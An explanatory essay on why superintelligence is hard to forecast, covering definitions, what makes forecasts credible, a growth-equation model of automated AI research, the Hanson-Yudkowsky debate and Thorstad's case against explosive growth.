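# Why superintelligence is hard to assess: plausible scenarios and credible forecasts

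## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast credible

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built such a system or observed an intelligence explosion, which roughly means runaway AI progress driven by AI itself. Forecasters still publish dates for superintelligence or for steps towards it, ranging from the next few years into the next century. They base these dates on theory, analogy or extrapolation from trends. A person can accept that superintelligence could come, and even find a detailed scenario convincing, without having a good reason to believe a particular date or probability.

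The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote it as covering any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect well ahead of the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A system that surpassed every living mathematician but lacked social skills would therefore not qualify. The intellect could run on any hardware and need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, although they do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and do badly at much that a single brain can do,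 such as holding a conversation in real time.

Most published dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence. AGI is a system that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. To date superintelligence from an AGI forecast, a forecaster must also estimate how long it would take to get from one to the other.

The best-known reason to expect a short gap comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose people build a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) cites an earlier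 version of the idea in a 1959 paper of Good's, and Alan Turing's suggestion in 1951 that once machine thinking had begun "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Present-day writers call the loop recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. The loop becomes an intelligence explosion if it speeds up until years of advances take months or less. Good's argument gives a reason to expect the loop but leaves its speed open, since each improvement might also be harder to find than the one before. Working out which effect is stronger requires a growth equation rather than a definition.

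In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and that minds running such experiments much faster still would leave us about as far behind as we have left the other animals. His claim that prediction fails applies to what happens after that point, so he could still forecast when it would come. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which did not require a model of how a superhuman mind would behave.

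### Four events under one name

A forecast that advanced AI will arrive in 2030 could refer to any of several events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three. The first is a system gaining the capability, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is the start of social change, when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked and revised it.

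AI systems automating AI research is a separate, fourth event because the intelligence explosion depends on it. Sarma and colleagues list it among eight definitions of AGI that forecasters use. Current systems write code for AI laboratories, help design experiments and supply training data for later models, but this event requires systems that can do all or nearly all of the work, which is a much higher threshold. Such a system might still be mediocre at law or nursing, so this event could come before AGI in the broad sense.

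The gaps between these events can be long. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also warn against assuming a similar delay for AI, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That comparison is a little uneven, because the user count measures only adoption. The electricity figure measures the delay between adoption and its effect on output, which is what is in dispute.

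An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

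Evidence about one event can also mislead about another. Stable employment figures are weak evidence about whether a laboratory has a system that can do its research, and an impressive demonstration does little to help predict when office work will change.

### From possible to credibly forecast

People arguing about superintelligence often mix up four claims of increasing strength. An outcome is possible if neither logic nor the known laws of nature rule it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a causal route to it in which each step seems realistic. It is probable if it is more likely than not, after accounting for all the ways that route could fail. Someone has credibly forecast it if other people have good reason to trust the probability they gave, whether high or low.

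Some have doubted that superintelligence is even possible. Vinge cites the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds, and concedes that if they are right, the singularity may never happen. For anyone who sets such doubts aside, Good's argument establishes only that superintelligence is plausible. A scenario, meaning a coherent account of how events could unfold, also establishes only plausibility. We should be much less confident that a scenario is probable than that it is plausible. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance.

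People who agree that a thinking machine is possible can still disagree widely about how close it is, as they did at a workshop Vinge describes. Thinking Machines Corporation held the workshop in August 1992 to discuss how to build such a machine. Participants broadly agreed that a mind could exist on something other than a brain, and most expected hardware to match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion.

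Credibility, unlike the other three, describes the forecast and the method behind it rather than the event. An event can be probable even if nobody is in a position to know that it is. A credible forecast can also assign a low probability, as when a weather service puts the chance of rain at 5%. Plausibility is enough for some purposes. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts in much the same way.

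### Tomorrow's rain and the first superintelligence

People have good reason to trust a forecast when four conditions hold. There is a clear test of whether the forecast came true. The forecaster can draw on comparable past cases or on a model that others have checked against outcomes. Forecasters have had feedback on earlier forecasts, and the date falls within a span over which they have shown skill. A forecast of rain for tomorrow meets all four conditions.

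A rain gauge can test a forecast of rain, but nothing similar exists for superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition includes no list of domains and no margin that counts as "greatly". The first such system might also sit unannounced inside a company, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests could establish the broad, real-world capabilities that cause most concern. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and that the change had no single decisive tipping point. There is no agreed way to show whether he is right. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website on which people post probabilities for future events, write concrete criteria for each question so that it can be settled. These criteria describe something narrower than AGI as most people conceive it. Because narrower targets are easier to hit, Sarma and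 colleagues think that the practice probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

A meteorologist can draw on records of thousands of earlier days. If rain fell on 30 of the last 100 October days in a town, the base rate is 30%. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a set of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. There are no past superintelligences to form a reference class. A forecaster can widen the class to all new technologies or to earlier advances in AI, but must then argue that its members are similar enough to superintelligence to be informative. Meteorologists also have physical models that they compare with the actual weather every day. AI forecasters have scaling laws, which look comparable. These are regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power its makers use. Sarma and colleagues accept that scaling laws and trends in computing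 power have real predictive value. However, they predict computing power and measured performance, and nobody has been able to check the link from those quantities to superintelligence.

The two cases differ most in feedback. A weather forecaster learns by tomorrow night whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and no one did. This is almost no evidence that he was poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes many claims at 55% will be wrong on 45% of them. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030, and it too will yield a single result. According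 to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Bostrom moved away from Vinge's kind of argument in his 2014 book and took his dates from surveys of experts. But experts on AI have no track record of predicting AGI either.

The remaining condition is the time span, because forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. A forecaster who does well on tomorrow's rain has no special authority about a given afternoon next spring. In the late 1990s, Bostrom made the same point about Moore's law, the long-running trend by which computer chips doubled in power every year or two. He thought the law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. The doubling might continue after that, but nobody could use the law to argue that it would. If superintelligence is close, this condition is less of a problem than the others. As of early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to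 four years, and forecasters do have a record over spans of that length. But Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to an event without precedent.

Smaller claims do better on all four counts. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks without human help. People could test that claim, repeat the test with longer projects, and learn from the results within a year or two, though this milestone is a long way from superintelligence.

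### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters who lack a proven method usually start from what psychologists call the inside view or the outside view. An inside-view forecast is based on the details and causes of the case at hand, while an outside-view forecast sets those details aside and is based on how similar cases turned out. LessWrong's *inside outside view*, an entry on a discussion site about reasoning, gives the example of someone who can do a fifth of a project each day. On the inside view, they will finish in five days. But they have finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, so on the outside view they will take about thirty days.

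Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique, neglect the statistics of the past and become too optimistic by anchoring on plans and scenarios. The remedy is to correct this "inside view" with an "outside view" based on how similar past cases turned out. According to the course notes *The outside view*, forecasts typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and planners have used a database of past projects to adjust estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. This correction is harder to apply to superintelligence, because it is less clear which past cases count as similar, and the forecast changes with the cases chosen. The two terms have also come to be used so broadly that Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, proposed in 2021 that people stop using them (*Inside vs.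 outside view*, Effective Altruism Forum).

People have responded to these difficulties in three ways. Some reason from the mechanism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, treats the intelligence explosion as a question about the growth that follows when a mind uses its thinking to make better minds. Others start from history and want strong evidence before they believe that AI will develop and spread at a different pace from earlier technologies. A third group declines to give a number because they think neither the mechanism nor the history can support a trustworthy one.

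## The case that AI research could speed itself up

Some people think we can learn about an intelligence explosion before one happens by studying the process that would drive it. Good described that process but left its speed open. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the speed as a question of the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much improvement results from the work AI systems put into building better AI. If the returns are high enough, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible, but if they are low, the improvements shrink and the process gradually stops.

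His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While k was below one, the neutron level rose after each adjustment and then settled. When Fermi raised k to 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without this delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could work this out in advance because he understood neutrons and uranium. Someone with only a chart of the earlier readings would have expected the level to settle again.

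Yudkowsky accepted that nobody understood intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. He hoped to learn whether self-improving AI would fall above or below the critical value, but he thought we probably cannot know when an intelligence explosion would happen.

### Why past trends could break

Human researchers produced all the technological trends that forecasters now extrapolate. If AI systems take over the research, those trends may not continue at the same pace. Yudkowsky makes this point with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. Economists had observed the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, during years when the American central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank accepted more inflation in the hope of reducing unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas concluded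 that to predict the effects of a new policy, forecasters need a model of what causes the observed pattern.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Moore's law. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human engineers, who are then replaced by programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling still takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe these figures. He defends only the qualitative claim that faster engineers should produce faster progress, unless chips happen to become much harder to design just when AI systems start designing them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating Moore's law, once suggested to him that the difficulty might rise at the same rate as the engineers' ability, which would preserve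 the old trend. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, distrusted the whole approach. Nobody can directly measure the "difficulty" of designing a chip the way they can count its transistors, and Hanson thought that people should test new abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The Lucas critique gives a good reason to doubt that old trends would survive the automation of research, but it doesn't help predict what would replace them.

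### Evidence from brains

Sceptics have argued that self-improvement must stall because most hard problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution produced an enormous gain in ability without a hundredfold increase in brain size. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, was not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Most of the gain probably came from changes in how the brain works. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if size alone had been enough, modern humans would have evolved much faster.

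He also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with slightly less. If further thinking had little value, evolution would have shrunk the brain and used the energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Brains grew instead, so better mental algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. An intelligence explosion requires the same pattern, in which one improvement makes the next more valuable.

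This is decent evidence against the claim that gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, but much weaker evidence about AI. Yudkowsky grants that we can learn very little from the fossil record about the size of the returns, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the pressure towards bigger brains did not continue indefinitely. Evolving brains also could not redesign themselves, and what was hard for natural selection may be easy for engineers, or the reverse.

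### The growth equation

Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side write down their assumed returns as curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have since done a version of this with an equation that economists use to model innovation. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that AI systems able to do all AI research could set off a runaway loop without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the case. Its 22 authors include Eth, Davidson, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

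Both papers concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years. Software here includes algorithms, training data and research methods. The equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the level of AI software, or roughly the amount of useful work that a fixed stock of chips can do. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

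Dividing both sides by A turns this into an equation for the growth rate, the proportion by which A rises in a given time:

growth rate = A^(−β) · E^λ

If β were zero, the same team would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles. With human researchers, a company can keep the growth rate steady only by hiring enough of them that E^λ grows as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then produces λ/β doublings of A. Chan and colleagues call this ratio r, the returns to research effort.

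Automation changes what determines E. Suppose AI systems do all of the research and A doubles because each system now needs half as much computing power to run. The company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has, so E doubles too. In general E = kA, where k is now just a constant that converts software level into research effort. Substituting kA for E gives:

growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

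How A grows depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, A's percentage growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, A keeps growing but at an ever lower percentage rate. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1. It is stricter than the condition for Fermi's pile, because an r above one produces growth faster than any exponential, while a k above one produced only exponential growth.

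The step from A to E is less secure than the rest of the algebra. It is straightforward when software improvements make existing systems cheaper to run. When they make systems more capable instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that effective research effort rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, because one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

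The step also requires full automation. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, however good the AI systems were at the rest. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others suggesting that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough, at least when AI improves hardware as well as software. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

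### A worked example

Suppose that AI systems have just taken over all AI research and that the first doubling of A takes 4 months. According to the last equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If λ−β is 0.1, this factor is about 0.933. The second doubling takes 3.7 months, the third 3.5, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

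4 + 4(0.933) + 4(0.933)² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 60 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into about five years, or about 31 months if λ−β is 0.2. If λ−β is −0.1, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so infinitely many doublings would not fit into any finite time.

| λ−β | Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | Time for infinitely many |
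|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 months | 29 months | 31 months |
| 0.1 | 30 months | 45 months | 60 months |
| 0 | 40 months | 80 months | never |
| −0.1 | 56 months | 167 months | never |

A would grow a millionfold in under four years if λ−β were 0.1, but would take almost fourteen years if it were −0.1. The difference would be hard to see at first, because after one year A would have grown about ninefold in the first case and about sevenfold in the second.

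Predicted dates become very unstable near the threshold. If λ−β were 0.01, the infinite series would take about 48 years to complete. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random times. It proves that if a forecaster cannot rule out values of λ−β arbitrarily close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even if an explosion is certain. A forecaster could therefore be confident in the mechanism and still have no sensible average date to report.

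### What the infinity means

No real quantity can become infinite, so the model would stop describing reality at some point before the 60 months are up. Chips have a maximum speed, some problems have to be solved in sequence, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well and then fails as the process levels off. A forecast therefore has to estimate how much A improves before the model fails.

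In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now a month away and the population is still finite, as Li and colleagues observe, so the 1960 forecast is a warning about extrapolating such curves.

Ord gives a more specific reason to discard the infinity. The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Reaching infinity by a fixed date would require infinitely many rounds, so the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Long training runs currently take three months or more, and even much faster ones would take some minimum time.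 Any fixed minimum rules out the infinity, however large the gain in each round.

This does not rule out an intelligence explosion in the sense that matters here. Ord finds that growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed, and Li and colleagues find the same for a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research. A company may also be able to shorten the generation time by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

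Ord also questions what these models describe. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, then a rising A means more AI workers rather than cleverer ones, and he suggests calling the result a labour explosion. He thinks the models may be something like a lower bound, because the AI workers could also spend their time on becoming more intelligent. But we cannot infer from a lower bound on labour when superintelligence would arrive. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports, guesses that a millionfold increase might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable, but there is no established method for making that conversion.

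### Putting numbers into the equation

Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements have been taking to double training efficiency, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

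They also explain why research effort could jump so much. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. From these figures they calculate the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, which may be optimistic.

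An average λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. In the economists' original model, as Ord describes it, λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio r stayed the same, progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The uncertainty in r is a bigger problem. The central estimates for the three subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress slows down. With β near 1, the worked example's values of 0.1 and −0.1 correspond to an r of about 1.1 and 0.9. That difference is enough to change the outcome, and all three intervals are far wider.

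The intervals also leave out some sources of error. Research effort and computing power grew together over the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from more computing power. That would make the true r lower than estimated. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make the true r higher. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort indirectly, by counting people who published papers. Economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than any growth in the worked example.

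In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) went further and estimated how likely this mechanism is to produce large speed-ups. Besides r, their model includes the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing value of adding more researchers in parallel, and the distance between current software and its ultimate limits. They estimated a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten. Both estimates are conditional on AI systems being able to fully automate AI research, and neither is a forecast of when that will happen.

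The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers. Its estimate of the limits of software is based on guesses from interviews with various people. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one author agreed that critics could fairly ask for a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. The numbers were offered in good faith, but they summarise judgement, and nobody has been able to test a similar model against a past case.

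### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

The most serious theoretical objection is that AI researchers need chips for experiments. If a company suddenly had millions of automated researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to test their ideas. In the equation, E would stop rising with A. The growth rate would then fall as A^(−β), and with β close to 1, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before.

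Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. The same chips could therefore run more experiments as software improved, and the loop could continue.

Whether this reply works depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run a hundred experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run. Researchers then make training twice as efficient. Each old experiment now needs half as much computing power, but the company can also train a model that is effectively twice as large. If experiments have to grow along with the largest model to remain informative, the company can still run only a hundred. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of limited data by Whitfill and Wu, which suggests that an explosion from software alone is not possible if the computing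 power that experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the need for large experiments would limit how much automated researchers could speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, so researchers who tested it only at small scale could have underrated it. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this. They might also find improvements that take few experiments or none. Historical data cannot settle the question, because companies were buying more chips throughout.

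Both the objection and the reply assume a fixed supply of computing power, but the supply is still growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort. If they lasted until AI contributed as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow much faster, even if the software loop could not sustain itself. But more workers do not guarantee proportionally more discoveries, and some of this growth depends on building chips and power stations.

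AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. They know whether improvements from small experiments hold up in their largest models, and how they divide research spending among human staff, experiments and running AI workers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this information, because outsiders cannot estimate r properly without it.

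## The case for starting from history

The growth equation gives an inside view of AI research. People who start from history distrust inside-view forecasts, even carefully modelled ones, partly because of what psychologists have found about plans.

### Why detailed plans run late

The best-known example is a textbook project, described in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* and at more length in Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s Kahneman set up a team to write a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year they had an outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

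He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and the textbook was never used.

Fox's estimate had been as optimistic as the rest. He knew what had happened to the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast until Kahneman asked. The team had extrapolated from their first chapters, which were the easiest, and they could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials that slowed them down. Any one of these was unlikely, but a long project can go wrong in so many ways that something usually does. The other teams' completion times included the delays that those teams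 had also failed to foresee.

More detail can make a forecast worse. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) cites an experiment in which people planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

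A detailed account of how AI will automate research could have the same weakness, because its author can picture the steps more easily than the delays. But in these studies, people predicted when they would finish their own work, which is quite different from predicting a new technology. Kahneman also calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He recommends using past cases as a baseline only if the reference class is well chosen, and then adjusting for what is known about the present case.

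### Hanson against the sudden takeover

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, applied this method to AI. He counted four abrupt jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and thought another could leave the economy doubling every week to a month. Critics of the historical approach often object that history already contains sharp accelerations, which Hanson accepts and uses as the basis for his forecast. The objection is stronger against people who cite history as evidence that AI will be gradual, since they must justify comparing AI with electricity rather than with the industrial revolution as a whole.

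Hanson also used history to argue against the idea that one small group or machine would suddenly leave everyone behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. They also discussed computer emulations of human brains, which Hanson expected to come first. Today's leading systems are neither hand-coded nor emulations, so both men were reasoning about routes the field has not taken so far.

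In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that each time growth has sped up, the first people to adopt the new way of growing have gained a smaller advantage. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not get far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He thought early advantages had shrunk partly because people had become better at copying each other's ideas, and partly because economies had come to depend on one another. He also suggested that fewer generations now pass in the time the economy takes to double, so early leads have less time to compound. He acknowledged that this last reason depends on how long a generation lasts, and AI systems could copy themselves far faster than people have children.

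Hanson's main example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up, even though it had seemed to have an ideal start as a self-improving group. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

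Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes its designers only slightly better at designing, whereas an AI system that improved its own thinking would apply the whole improvement to the next round. Hanson could not see why AI systems would accumulate more of an advantage than teams of people with tools. Hanson's point about small insights is weaker against Chan and colleagues' version of the argument, in which a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Its data centres would hold a large community of builders, although the company would still need outside users to tell it what worked.

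### Whose simplifications to trust

The disagreement about Engelbart stemmed from a disagreement about method. Every forecast simplifies by keeping some features of a case and ignoring others. Hanson preferred the simplifications economists use to study growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on other cases. He thought Yudkowsky was relying on his own concepts, which few others had adopted or tested.

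Yudkowsky answered that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket from the inside because they understand each part precisely. For homework and building projects, people predict better by looking at how similar cases turned out. When something is new and the underlying causes have changed, he thought both methods fail. The best anyone can do then is take what he called the "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side. His claim that faster engineers would speed up progress was a conclusion of this kind.

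Yudkowsky also questioned whether Hanson met his own standard. Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence included machine workers that became cheaper over time, but not machines that thought faster than people. Hanson replied that economists start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky pointed out that a hundred times as many people generally cannot do what the original group could do in a hundred times as long, because much work has to happen in sequence. This is a good objection, because a model can pass decades of tests and still leave out a variable that barely changed during those decades.

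Hanson put the chance that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. More generally, he advised holding a conclusion less firmly the further its concepts are from the cases on which people have tested them. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he still called untested concepts his main criticism of discussions about AI risk. AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thought it was too early to put much effort into that risk because people would know more about the problem later.

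### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Hanson accepted that growth could speed up enormously. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that this is unlikely. He grants for the sake of argument that AI might come close to human intelligence, but disputes that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it surpassed us by as much as we surpass mice. In his view, a claim this ambitious needs many excellent reasons in its favour, and we should think it very improbable until someone supplies them.

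Thorstad's best-documented premise is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

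But the growth equation already accounts for this through β. Progress can still accelerate if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and the chip figures are a problem for Thorstad's argument. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings in the number of transistors, so r was about 5, well above the threshold of 1. If better chips had raised research effort in proportion, progress would have accelerated even though each doubling was harder than the last.

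Another of Thorstad's premises is that a few slow steps can bottleneck a whole process, and he expects mining, power supply and factory construction to be hard to speed up. This is a strong objection to growth through repeated thousandfold improvements, but a much weaker one to the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues consider, which could happen even if some steps stayed slow.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much energy, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues accept that growth must stop somewhere, but we can infer little from limits on transistor size about where software would reach its limits.

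His remaining premise concerns intelligence itself. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase, but it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

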